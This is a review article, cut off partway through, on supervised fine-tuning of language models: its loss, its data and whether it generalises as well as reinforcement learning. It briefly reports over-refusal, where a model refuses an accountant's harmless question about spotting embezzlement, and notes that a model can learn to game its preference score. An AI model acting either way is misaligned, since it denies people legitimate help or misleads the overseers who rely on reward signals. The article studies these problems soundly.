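# Supervised fine-tuning on instruction and safety data: how well it generalises and what it lacks without negative feedback

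## What is supervised fine-tuning, and what are the two complaints against it?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a language model on examples of the answers it should give. Developers take a model that has already learned to predict text, show it requests paired with good answers, and adjust its parameters to make those answers more probable. Many pairs cover ordinary work such as translating, summarising or writing code. Others cover harmful requests, for which the example answer is often a refusal. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the training that follows pretraining, treats SFT as the foundation for the later stages.

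*From Instructions to Intrinsic Human Values* (Yao, Yi and colleagues, 2023), a survey of what developers try to align models with, describes two long-standing complaints about SFT. The first is that it generalises poorly to inputs the model was not trained on. The second is that it gives no negative feedback, meaning no signal that lowers the probability of a particular answer because it is bad.

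### From continuing text to answering

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. Given the text so far, the model assigns every token on the list a probability of coming next. A program picks one according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. A base model has been trained only to predict the next token in a large text collection, so it continues the text it is given, even when that text is a question. In Lambert's example, a base model might follow "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" and more questions like it. *Post-training*, a draft textbook chapter by Jurafsky and Martin (2025), gives two failures from early work with GPT models (reprinted for a university course in O'Connor, 2025, *Instructions and Alignment*). Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model wrote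 "Explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old." Asked to translate "The small dog" into French, it wrote that the small dog crossed the road.

A base model may produce the right answer but fail to stop there. When Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it correctly continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an executive order and the place of 2009 in the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, answered the same prompt in two sentences. *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024) calls this problem an objective mismatch, because the model is trained to match the statistics of text while the user wants a task done.

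Instruction pairs address the mismatch by example. Each contains a request, such as "Translate to French: The small dog", and the answer the model should give, "Le petit chien". Safety pairs have the same form. In one that Jurafsky and Martin take from Bianchi and colleagues, the request is for a list of ways to embezzle money, and the answer begins "I can't fulfill that request" and warns that embezzlement is a serious crime. Bianchi and colleagues took harmful questions from existing collections, had a language model paraphrase them and write the safe answers, and then checked the answers by hand.

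Before training, code called a chat template turns each pair into one sequence of tokens. It puts markers around each message to identify it as the developer's standing instructions, the user's request or the assistant's answer. When someone uses the model, the template ends the sequence with the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues from there until it produces an end marker. A fine-tuned assistant is therefore still continuing text, but fine-tuning has changed which continuations are probable after the opening marker.

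### The loss

Training drives down a number, the loss. For a prompt x and an example answer y it is

L = −Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here π(y_t | x, y_<t) is the probability the model assigns to the answer's t-th token, given the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens, and the sum runs over all the answer's tokens.

In the French capital example, the answer has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop and the end marker. If the base model gives them probabilities of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.25, their negative natural logarithms are 2.30, 0.69 and 1.39, which add up to an L of 4.38. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the three probabilities, 0.0125, or one in eighty. After some training, the probabilities might be 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. L would then be 0.38, and the model would produce exactly this answer about 68 times in a hundred.

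Prompt masking leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, so the model uses the request as context but is not trained to write requests. The masked share can be large. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), an open account of how a team at Amazon trained an assistant from a public base model, reports 9.01 million SFT examples with 44.5 billion tokens, of which 27.0 billion count towards the loss. Lambert points out that, apart from the masking, the loss is the same as in pretraining. Developers change the data and use a lower learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. For OLMo 2, an open model, the peak learning rate was 3 × 10⁻⁴ in pretraining and 1 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT.

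Each probability in the sum depends on the example's earlier tokens, not on tokens the model would have chosen. Chaudhari and colleagues call this behaviour cloning, a term from reinforcement learning. The model learns to reproduce what a demonstrator did, with no chance to try something else and learn from the result.

### Where the answers come from

People wrote many of the early pairs. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants, hired labellers wrote answers to about 13,000 instructions. The Aya collection includes 204,000 pairs from 3,000 volunteers, fluent speakers of 65 languages. Writing at that scale is slow and expensive, so researchers also reuse existing datasets. For example, a template can make an instruction pair from a film review labelled for sentiment by adding the question "How does the reviewer feel about the movie?" and turning the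 label into the answer. Super-NaturalInstructions similarly provides written instructions for 1,616 tasks from existing language-processing research.

Language models now supply more of the examples than people do. In Self-Instruct, an early method of this kind, a model generated both the requests and the answers. Lambert recalls that soon after ChatGPT appeared, human-written sets of as few as 10,000 examples gave the best results, whereas large synthetic sets now work best on most tasks. Tülu 3 used about a million pairs, mostly synthetic, from teacher models (models whose answers serve as another model's training examples) such as GPT-4o. Chang and colleagues took every prompt and answer from 17 public datasets, several of which already contained output from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3 or other models. They sort the mixture into agent tasks, chat, science, mathematics, code and coding agents. Safety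 is not a separate category, so results from open recipes like this one may not apply to refusals.

Answers written by people or by a teacher model are off-policy data, because they don't come from the model being trained. On-policy data are answers sampled from that model. SFT usually uses off-policy data and reinforcement learning usually uses on-policy data, but neither method is defined by where its data come from. In rejection sampling, for instance, developers sample several answers from their own model, keep the ones that score well, and train on those with the ordinary SFT loss. So when an experiment finds that reinforcement learning beats SFT, the source of the answers may explain part of the difference.

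### The usual sequence of training

SFT is rarely used alone. It is the first of three steps in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in the sequence that InstructGPT made standard. In the second step, people compare answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model, which is a language model altered to output a single score, r, to their choices. In the common Bradley-Terry form, the probability that a person prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance of being preferred. In the third step, the assistant writes its own answers to further prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A penalty keeps the assistant from changing too much during this step. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for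 the reward model and 31,000 for the RL.

Chaudhari and colleagues say that SFT remains in the training sequence, despite its faults, because RL needs a reasonable starting point. An RL algorithm learns from the model's own attempts, so it learns little when nearly all of them are useless.

Recent recipes keep SFT and add more stages after it. Chang and colleagues follow SFT with seven rounds of RL. The early rounds reward mathematics and code answers that a program can check. They put RLHF last because a model can more easily learn to game its preference score. They also argue that SFT builds capability rather than just preparing the model for RL. But SFT and the first RL rounds left substantial room for improvement, since a later round on instruction following raised the score on IFBench, a test of obeying exact constraints, from 63.8 to 77.8. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts direct preference optimisation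 between SFT and RL and reports gains at each stage. This method trains on pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model.

SFT can also come after RL. For the largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence first used RL to train five specialists, merged their weights into one model, and then ran SFT on demonstrations to close the remaining gaps. However, the model they started from was more than a bare base model, because an extended phase of pretraining had already included instruction-following data and agent transcripts in the chat format.

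### The two complaints

Yao and colleagues say that SFT trains stably and converges quickly, but in a single sentence they criticise it for "poor generalization to unseen user inputs as well as a lack of negative feedback". They cite no study and run no experiment to support either complaint. The passage is part of a brief overview of alignment methods, and the next paragraph presents RL as the answer to both problems, although RL requires more resources, is less stable, and is sensitive to its settings.

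The complaint about missing negative feedback, at least in its narrow form, follows from the loss. Raising the probability of "Paris" from 0.10 to 0.80 takes a total of 0.70 from the other possible first tokens. But L is the same whether the remaining 0.20 sits on "The", which could open a good sentence, or on "Lyon", so nothing in the training marks one as worse than the other. Likewise, a safety pair raises the probability of a refusal, and the harmful answer becomes less likely only along with everything else the model might have said. The formula doesn't show whether the lack of negative feedback does much damage in practice.

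The complaint about generalisation is less well supported, and other parts of the survey weaken it. Yao and colleagues report that performance on tasks outside the training set improves as developers add more tasks to the instruction data. They also expect a reward model, the proposed remedy, to have trouble with outliers because it too learns from a limited sample of observed behaviour. The claim that generalisation is "poor" also lacks a comparison. A model could do far better on unfamiliar requests after SFT than before it, and still do worse than it would have done after RL.

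Chaudhari and colleagues later argued that SFT does not penalise a model for making things up, which makes harmful output easier to elicit. They also argued, citing work from 1988, that behaviour cloning is likely to fail on unfamiliar prompts because the model never explores answers outside the demonstrations. In September 2026, Lambert still held that RLHF generalises far better across domains than instruction tuning, and he counted negative feedback among RLHF's advantages.

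### What counts as an unseen input

The complaint about generalisation cannot be tested until "unseen" has a meaning, and researchers have used the word for quite different things. An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that the fine-tuning data did not contain, and it can differ from the data in at least these ways:

| What is new | In the training pairs | At the test |
|---|---|---|
| The task | translation and summarising | judging the sentiment of a review |
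| The wording | "Summarise this article" | "Give me the gist of this" |
| The rule | sums in base ten | sums in base nine |
| The subject | questions about cookery and travel | questions about tax law |
| The kind of harm | refusals of requests about embezzlement | a request for a phishing email |

A model's success with one kind of change to a prompt is weak evidence that it will succeed with another. For example, it may handle a change of wording but still calculate in base ten when the prompt specifies base nine.

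The survey's scale has three levels: tasks from categories that the designers held out of training, new data for a familiar type of task, and held-out examples from a dataset the model trained on. The last level is hardly out of distribution. Even the first, which is the most demanding, needs care because the tasks in instruction collections overlap. Super-NaturalInstructions contains 25 datasets for textual entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), so withholding one while training on the other 24 would test very little. The standard remedy, described by Jurafsky and Martin, is to group similar tasks into clusters and withhold a whole cluster at a time.

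Researchers often report the generalisation gap, which is the score on inputs like the training data minus the score on out-of-distribution inputs. The gap means little without the two scores, because a model can have a smaller gap and still be worse on both kinds of input. For example, a model that scores 90 and 70 has a gap of 20, while one that scores 50 and 45 has a gap of 5.

A model can also generalise refusals too far. After training on the embezzlement pair, it might refuse to help an accountant who asks how to spot embezzlement in a company's books. Rejecting a harmless request, often because it resembles a harmful one, is called over-refusal. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on harmful requests of every new kind, so a fair test has to include harmless look-alikes.

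## What does training on instruction pairs achieve?

A large model fine-tuned on some tasks usually gets better at others it has never seen, so the complaint about poor generalisation looks weak when the comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning. What improves is less clear. People may prefer a fine-tuned model's answers because more of them are correct, or because they are clearer, fuller and better laid out, and several of the best-known evaluations can't separate the two.

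### Withholding whole groups of tasks

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, ran an early test that closely fits the complaint. They took a Google base model with 137 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and turned 62 existing datasets into instruction pairs, using ten handwritten templates for each. They sorted the datasets into 12 clusters and withheld one cluster at a time, training a separate copy of the model for each test. The copy tested on textual entailment was also trained without paraphrase data, because the two tasks are so similar.

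The resulting model, FLAN, beat GPT-3, a larger OpenAI base model, on 20 of 25 datasets when both were tested zero-shot, meaning without worked examples in the prompt. FLAN also beat GPT-3 on ten datasets when only GPT-3 was given worked examples. These counts use whichever prompt template did best on a development set, which slightly favours FLAN, and the two models had different pretraining. A fairer comparison is with FLAN's own base model, which FLAN also beat on most datasets.

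Training on a wider variety of tasks improved performance on unseen ones. Wei and colleagues held out three clusters of tasks and trained on the others, adding one cluster at a time up to seven. The average score on the held-out tasks rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and showed no sign of levelling off. Model size mattered even more, since the same training helped models of 68 and 137 billion parameters but made models of 8 billion or fewer worse at unseen tasks. Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the roughly 40 training tasks used up the smaller models' capacity.

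These tests mostly measured accuracy on short answers that a program could score, so FLAN's gains did not come from writing more pleasing prose. A model can score higher because it has become more skilled at a task or because it has become better at identifying the task from the prompt, and there are signs of the latter. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tasks written as sentences to complete, which is what a base model already does. On tasks such as sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection, the base model with worked examples in its prompt generally came close to FLAN without them.

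### What labellers preferred, and what the benchmarks measured

FLAN's tasks came from research datasets, and people mostly ask assistants for other things. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, tested models on requests from OpenAI customers who were excluded from the training data. This is an easier test of generalisation than FLAN's, because the training data still included the same kinds of request.

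Labellers ranked the RLHF model first, followed by the SFT model, then GPT-3 with a carefully chosen prompt containing worked examples, and plain GPT-3 last. At the largest model size, they preferred the RLHF model to plain GPT-3 85% of the time and to the prompted version 71% of the time. A good prompt therefore provided some of the improvement without further training.

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN's collection. Labellers preferred this model only 29.8% of the time over the one trained on a much smaller set of labellers' demonstrations. Classification and question answering, the main tasks in such collections, made up about 18% of customers' requests, while brainstorming and open-ended writing made up about 57%. FLAN's training carried over less well to everyday requests than it had to held-out research tasks.

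Preference and accuracy came apart when Ouyang and colleagues ran standard benchmarks on the same models. These are some of the results for the largest size, 175 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | SFT | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA: answer is true | 28.4% | 51.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA: answer is true and informative | 25.1% | 27.1% | 68.9% |
| HellaSwag: picks the sensible ending | 78.1% | 75.3% | 80.7% |
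| DROP: questions about a passage (F1 score) | 27.5 | 15.8 | 15.2 |
| French to English translation (BLEU score) | 38.9 | 36.9 | 34.3 |

TruthfulQA contains 817 questions, many of which invite a popular misconception. SFT nearly doubled the share of true answers but hardly changed the share that were both true and informative. About a quarter of the SFT model's answers were true but uninformative. SFT changed how the model answered, arguably for the better, without giving it more knowledge.

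Most of the SFT model's fall on DROP was probably due to the format of its answers. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 35.3 and the SFT model 35.9, so the SFT model could still do the task when the prompt showed what an answer should look like.

The RLHF model in the table started from a different SFT model than the one shown, so the three models are not successive stages of one training run. That starting model had made two passes through the demonstrations instead of 16, with some pretraining text mixed in. The RL stage also included further training on pretraining text, and a version without that text did worse on the last three benchmarks.

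### A thousand examples

If SFT mostly changes how a model responds, it might not need much data. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *LIMA* by fine-tuning a 65-billion-parameter model from Meta on 1,000 examples, with no RL or preference data. They took 750 examples from websites where people post questions, how-to guides and stories, wrote 200 themselves, and took 50 from Super-NaturalInstructions. The requests varied widely, but the answers shared one helpful style. For instance, they kept only Stack Exchange answers that were highly rated, 1,200 to 4,096 characters long, and not written in the first person.

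Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers with those of other models on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer equal to or better than GPT-4's on 43% of prompts, Claude's on 46%, Google's Bard's on 58% and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, on 65%. These four models were April 2023 versions. People preferred GPT-4's answer on the other 57% of prompts. They also tended to prefer LIMA's answers to those of a model that Zhou and colleagues had trained from the same base model on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 machine-generated examples.

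These comparisons measured which answer people liked better. Nobody systematically checked whether LIMA's statements were true, and people could easily have preferred a fluent answer with a factual mistake.

Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA on 20 prompts with no related training example, such as a request to write a stand-up routine. It failed four and gave excellent answers to nine. In their main sample of 50 prompts, most of which did have a related example, it failed six and gave 25 excellent answers. They considered the results similar. That may be right, but with only 20 prompts, the true failure rate on new kinds of request could be much higher or lower than one in five.

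Multi-turn conversation is a clearer case of poor generalisation, which a small amount of dialogue data largely fixed. None of LIMA's 1,000 training examples had more than one turn, and in ten live conversations it failed on 15 of 42 turns. Zhou and colleagues added 30 example dialogues, retrained from the base model, and repeated the conversations from the same prompts. The new version failed on one of 46 turns, and the share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%.

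They also varied the training data for a smaller model of 7 billion parameters and had GPT-3.5 grade its answers for helpfulness on a six-point scale. Training on varied requests led to higher scores than training on uniform ones, and filtering the training answers raised scores by half a point. Using sixteen times as much data of the same kind made no difference. The filter removed short answers as well as bad ones, so some of the half-point gain may come from GPT-3.5 giving longer answers higher scores.

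Lower loss on held-out examples did not mean better answers, either. As training went on, LIMA got worse at predicting unseen Stack Exchange answers, but GPT-3.5 rated LIMA's own answers more highly. Ouyang and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern with InstructGPT, where the SFT loss on held-out demonstrations began to worsen after one pass through the data, yet labellers preferred models that had trained for longer.

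### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis to explain their result. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities are "learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. "Alignment" here means everything done to turn a base model into an assistant, including SFT.

On this view, 1,000 examples are enough because the base model can already do things like explain a recipe or plan a trip. Its training text is full of recipes and travel advice. Fine-tuning only has to make the model much more likely to answer a prompt than to continue it in some other way. A habit of answering helpfully need not depend on the subjects of the examples, which would explain why SFT carries over to new tasks.

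The same idea implies a limit on SFT. If a model's knowledge comes from pretraining, examples of good answers can't add what the base model lacks. A thousand pairs about tax law would teach a model to sound like a tax adviser, but its accuracy would still be limited by what it learned in pretraining. The main worry about training a weak model to imitate a stronger one is likewise that it will learn the stronger model's style without its knowledge.

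Trying to teach a model new facts at this stage may even do harm. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that SFT changes how confidently a model responds but not where it stores facts, and that forcing in new knowledge makes hallucination (stating made-up facts) worse. The tax model would then answer more fluently but less reliably.

Further support comes from comparing the probabilities that a base model and its fine-tuned version assign to each token. The probabilities differ mostly for stylistic tokens, which affect an answer's tone and layout more than its content. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) summarises this work and accepts that much of the change is superficial, but argues that the ability to reason through a problem may be less superficial.

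### Training on answers without the requests

LIMA's examples still paired requests with answers, so the pairs might have taught the model to follow instructions. *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* (An, Kim and Kim, 2024) removed that possibility with Response Tuning, which trains the model on the answers alone. For example, the model sees a suggested three-day itinerary for Paris but never the request for one. At test time it gets instructions as usual, and if it follows them, it can't have learned to do so from instruction pairs in fine-tuning.

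An and colleagues tested Response Tuning on four base models of 2 to 9 billion parameters, using the answers from three instruction datasets, including LIMA's. For the models they report on in detail, human raters rejected nearly all the answers given before tuning. After Response Tuning, the raters accepted 84% of answers from the 2-billion-parameter model and 90% from the larger model of the same family, averaged over the three datasets.

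Ordinary instruction tuning was still better, though usually not by much. With Llama 3.1 8B and LIMA's data, people called 82% of comparisons a tie and preferred the instruction-tuned model in 13% and the response-tuned one in 5%. GPT-4 had to pick a winner, and it chose the instruction-tuned model 60% of the time after adjusting for answer length. An and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned model's winning answers were often in a format better suited to the request. Pairing requests with answers therefore seems to teach a model which kind of answer fits which kind of request.

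This seems to contradict FLAN, where performance on unseen tasks dropped substantially when Wei and colleagues removed the instructions from the training data. But they kept the inputs, so the model was trained on, for example, an English sentence followed by its French translation, with no instruction to translate. That may have taught it to infer the task from the input and rely less on instructions. Response Tuning removes the inputs too, so it doesn't teach this habit. Response Tuning's base models were also several years newer, and their pretraining data may have contained far more questions with answers. An and colleagues point to Stack Exchange threads as a likely source.

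An and colleagues measured accuracy separately, on six benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, reasoning and mathematics. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 59.9 before any tuning, 56.2 after instruction tuning on Alpaca and 54.1 after Response Tuning on the same answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, its score fell from 55.7 to 51.0 after instruction tuning and to 43.6 after Response Tuning. Fine-tuning therefore raised the share of answers people accepted from almost none to almost all, while average accuracy fell. This is a clear case of better style without better accuracy, although the tuning data were general and not designed to improve these scores.

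### When the examples do target a skill

SFT looks less superficial when its data targets a particular skill. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares copies of Llama 3 8B, one trained on LIMA's 1,000 general examples and the others on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The task-specific copies did far better on their own tasks than the LIMA copy. General instruction data evidently doesn't bring out everything a model can do. But the mathematics examples also showed the model how to set out a solution, so it is unclear whether they taught it any mathematics.

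Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to measure how much of alignment is superficial. They counted as superficial whatever a base model can gain from changes to its output layer alone, which turns its internal state into token probabilities. In their tests, these changes removed all unsafe and toxic answers. They also improved mathematics by an average of 58% and truthfulness by an average of 78%, but did not account for everything that alignment had added. By this measure, learning to refuse and stay polite is a more superficial change than learning to solve problems.

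Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, object that nothing makes the output layer the right place to draw the line. They propose to measure instead how much information it takes to adapt a model. For a task T, a target score δ and a model with weights θ, they define the task's complexity as

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

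Here P is a program that can use the model, P_θ is that program running with the model's weights, and len(P) is its length in bits. The length includes everything used to adapt the model, such as a prompt, compressed training examples or extra weights, but not standard software libraries or the model itself. In these terms, the hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available. No one can compute the true minimum length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for the shortest programs they could find, and their figures are upper bounds.

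Without adaptation, the base models scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. One of these programs raised the score of the largest, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2% with only 4,358 bits. That is about 545 bytes, or a short paragraph of plain text, which is too short to teach much arithmetic. In general, the shortest useful programs were prompts, which leave the weights unchanged. Longer ones fine-tuned the model on part of a dataset, and the longest stored extra weights. On IFEval, which uses code to check whether answers follow instructions, every model reached its best score with little more than 1.25 megabytes. GSM8K and IFEval both score correctness, so this support for the hypothesis, unlike LIMA's, doesn't depend on which answers people prefer.

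Critics of the hypothesis, including Lambert, had argued that if the model already had the knowledge, a few examples should bring it to its best performance, and often they don't. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that reaching a high score can take far more information than reaching a decent one, which is why their definition includes a target score. The reply is fair, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. They set no limit on how long a program can be before the adaptation stops being superficial, and say they see no principled way to choose one.

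Their results also include a gain that is hard to describe as style. The best scores they could get from the pretrained version of SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, were 58.4% on GSM8K and 49.6% on IFEval, and the GSM8K score required a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. After its developers' full post-training, the model scored 82.8% and 70.5%. The post-training either added skill or brought out skill that none of the researchers' methods could reach. The gain can't all be attributed to SFT, since post-training often includes preference optimisation or RL as well. The post-training data also included training examples for both benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from practising those kinds of question.

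## Does it carry over to new inputs less well than reinforcement learning?

It usually does when developers run SFT the ordinary way. Models trained with RL have mostly scored higher on unfamiliar inputs, and in the best-known comparison SFT left a model worse at them than before training. Later experiments removed much or all of the difference by changing the SFT data but not the loss, so the weakness doesn't seem to be built into SFT. But the best data in those experiments came from models that had already gone through RL.

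### Three things that change together

A typical comparison of SFT with RL changes three things at once:

| | SFT, as usually done | RL, as usually done |
|---|---|---|
| Whose answers the model learns from | those of people or a teacher model | its own |
| What happens to bad answers | developers leave them out | training makes them less likely |
| How many answers per prompt | often one | several |

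Suppose researchers have 10,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they collect one correct solution to each from a stronger model. For RL, they sample eight solutions to each problem from the model being trained, then make the right ones more likely and the wrong ones less likely. The RL model learns from 80,000 solutions, all its own and many of them wrong. If it does better than the SFT model on physics questions, the cause could be the source of the solutions, the penalty on wrong ones or the larger number of solutions.

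And since RL usually follows some SFT, many comparisons are really between SFT alone and SFT followed by RL.

### Everyday instructions

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, ran one of the few comparisons that used open-ended requests. They studied summarisation and instruction following with LLaMA 7B, an early Meta base model. For summarisation, they trained models on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and tested them on news articles. For instruction following, they used models from an earlier project, AlpacaFarm, which had trained an SFT model on DaVinci003's answers and then trained an RLHF model starting from it.

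Kirk and colleagues tested the instruction-following models on three sets of requests. One was generated by the same process as the training data. AlpacaEval, which collects requests from other open datasets, differed moderately from the training data. Sequential Instructions was the hardest, because each request contained several steps that often built on each other. GPT-4 compared every answer with a reference answer, and a model's score was the share of comparisons it won.

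RLHF beat SFT on every test set, whether the inputs were familiar or new. The generalisation gap, meaning the difference between performance on familiar and new inputs, was about the same for both methods when the summarisers moved to news articles and when the assistants moved to AlpacaEval. RLHF's lead on those tests was therefore mostly one it already had on familiar inputs. RLHF's performance dropped clearly less than SFT's only on Sequential Instructions. Head-to-head comparisons favoured RLHF slightly more, as its win rate against SFT was about 3.5 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar requests.

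The study doesn't isolate the effect of any of the three differences between the models. The RLHF model learned from its own answers, got negative feedback on bad ones, and was trained on many more answers than the SFT model. It also benefited from human preference data that wasn't used to train the SFT model. In addition, RLHF models tended to write longer answers, which may have helped them in GPT-4's evaluations.

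Kirk and colleagues also tested the reward model without training on it, by sampling 16 answers from the SFT model and using the reward model to pick the best. This method, best-of-16, beat the SFT model on all the test sets, and on summarisation it also beat RLHF. The SFT model could evidently produce better answers than it usually gave, even on unfamiliar inputs. On news articles, best-of-16 had the same generalisation gap as plain SFT. Kirk and colleagues attribute this gap to the SFT model rather than the reward model, because the reward model's agreement with people fell only from 75.8% on Reddit summaries to 71.6% on news summaries.

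But RLHF also made summaries less varied. When Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries of the same post, the RLHF model's were much more alike than the SFT model's, in both wording and meaning. A third measure, based on contradictions between summaries, showed no real difference. A stronger penalty for moving away from the SFT model should have preserved variety, but variety fell further and so did performance. These results all come from summarisation. In early tests on instruction following, the researchers found no meaningful difference in variety, possibly because the measures suit short texts. Where RLHF does reduce variety, the loss matters for tasks such as brainstorming and for any method that samples many answers and keeps the best.

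### A rule that changes after training

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) found far larger differences when they changed the rules of a task after training. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a model that accepts text and images, and two tasks with checkable answers.

In the card game, the model has to combine the values of four cards into a formula that equals 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10. In the test, they counted as 11, 12 and 13, as specified in the prompt. In the navigation task, the model follows directions through city streets. It was trained on compass directions such as "northeast" and tested on relative ones such as "slightly left". Each task had a text version and an image version.

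Chu and colleagues gave the model some SFT, then continued with either RL or more SFT, using equal amounts of computation. The scores under the new rules, in per cent, were:

| Task | Starting model | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards in text (puzzles solved) | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards in images (puzzles solved) | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation in text (correct steps) | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
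| Navigation with images (correct steps) | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The results were similar when the rules stayed the same but the images changed. For example, Chu and colleagues trained a navigation model on routes in New York and tested it on a benchmark of routes in nine cities around the world. RL raised its score from 16.7% to 77.8%, while more SFT lowered it to 11.1%.

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% suggests that the model was making a consistent error, such as still answering in compass directions, rather than choosing at random. The new rule allowed six actions, so random choice would have got about one step in six right. Chu and colleagues show an overtrained navigation model making this kind of error by falling back on its training rule.

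In their comparison, RL and SFT also differed in more than the three usual ways. During RL on the card game, the model could try up to five times, and after each failure a checking program added a description of the error to the prompt. The SFT examples showed an expert's answer at the first attempt. At the test, a puzzle counted as solved if any attempt succeeded, which suited a model that had practised revising its answers. With one attempt allowed, RL improved performance under the new card rule by 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points with ten.

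Chu and colleagues tested part of this by running SFT on prompts that included failed attempts and the checker's messages. Performance under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that memorisation comes from the nature of SFT and not from its data. That conclusion goes further than the test supports, because the test added variety to the attempts but not to the rule, which was the obvious thing to vary.

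When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the base model, without SFT, every run failed because the model's answers were so long and disorganised that the checker couldn't reward them. RL also failed to fix a navigation model that had already had far too much SFT. So their results favour following a moderate amount of SFT with RL rather than with more SFT.

### Varying the rule in the SFT data

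Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, reproduced the failure and then looked for its cause. They used the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The SFT examples for Sokoban used the commands up, down, left and right. The test prompts used new names for these commands, such as 1 for up and 2 for down.

SFT models scored zero with the renamed commands. Lin and colleagues suspected that the models could still solve the puzzles but were ignoring the part of the prompt that had never changed in training. To test this, they gave a fine-tuned Llama model the new command names but marked its answers by the old ones. It scored 90%, almost the same as its 92% on ordinary puzzles, which showed that it could still solve them but was ignoring the new names.

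To fix this, Lin and colleagues changed the training data so that the model had to rely on the instruction. They replaced the four commands in each example with random words and explained in the prompt what each word meant, but kept the ordinary SFT loss. The Llama model's scores with unseen command names rose from zero to between 85% and 91%, and its score on ordinary puzzles barely changed.

The card game needed more than that. These are the Llama model's success rates, in per cent, after training on different data:

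| Training | Training rule | Face cards count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Some cards from 14 to 19 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 71 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| SFT, answers only, varied rules | 82 | 64 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| SFT, worked reasoning | 96 | 91 | 86 | 80 | 18 |
| SFT, worked reasoning, varied rules | 97 | 93 | 89 | 82 | 23 |
| RL after brief SFT | 92 | 87 | 76 | 65 | 37 |

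The column where face cards count as 11, 12 and 13 is the test that Chu and colleagues used. It changes the rule and also introduces numbers above 10, which the model had not practised with. Training on varied rules alone raised the score on this test to only 6%, so Lin and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that varied prompts resolve the failures Chu and colleagues reported. Training on examples that set out the reasoning steps before the answer raised the score to 86%, even though the rule in the training prompts never changed.

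The worked reasoning came from Qwen3-8B, a newer model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with RL. They sampled 16 solutions to each problem from it and kept the correct ones. The SFT model never received negative feedback itself, but it learned to copy a model that had. The experiment shows that SFT can pass on what another model learned through RL, but not that SFT could have reached the same point without RL.

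The RL results used for comparison were also uneven. On ordinary Sokoban puzzles, the Llama model reached only 43% with RL, compared with 99% for SFT on worked reasoning, which looks more like a bad RL run than a limit of the method. On five-card puzzles, RL scored 37% and SFT 23%. For every method, Lin and colleagues reported the saved version of the model with the best average across the tests, including the unfamiliar ones. Developers who can't see the unfamiliar inputs in advance would have to choose a version some other way, and would probably get lower scores.

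### Matching the source and number of answers

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the best attempt to separate the differences between supervised fine-tuning and RL, in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems and tested it on twelve benchmarks from other areas, such as science, planning and everyday physical reasoning. For RL, they sampled eight complete answers (rollouts) per problem. RL raised the average benchmark score from 33.8 to 43.8.

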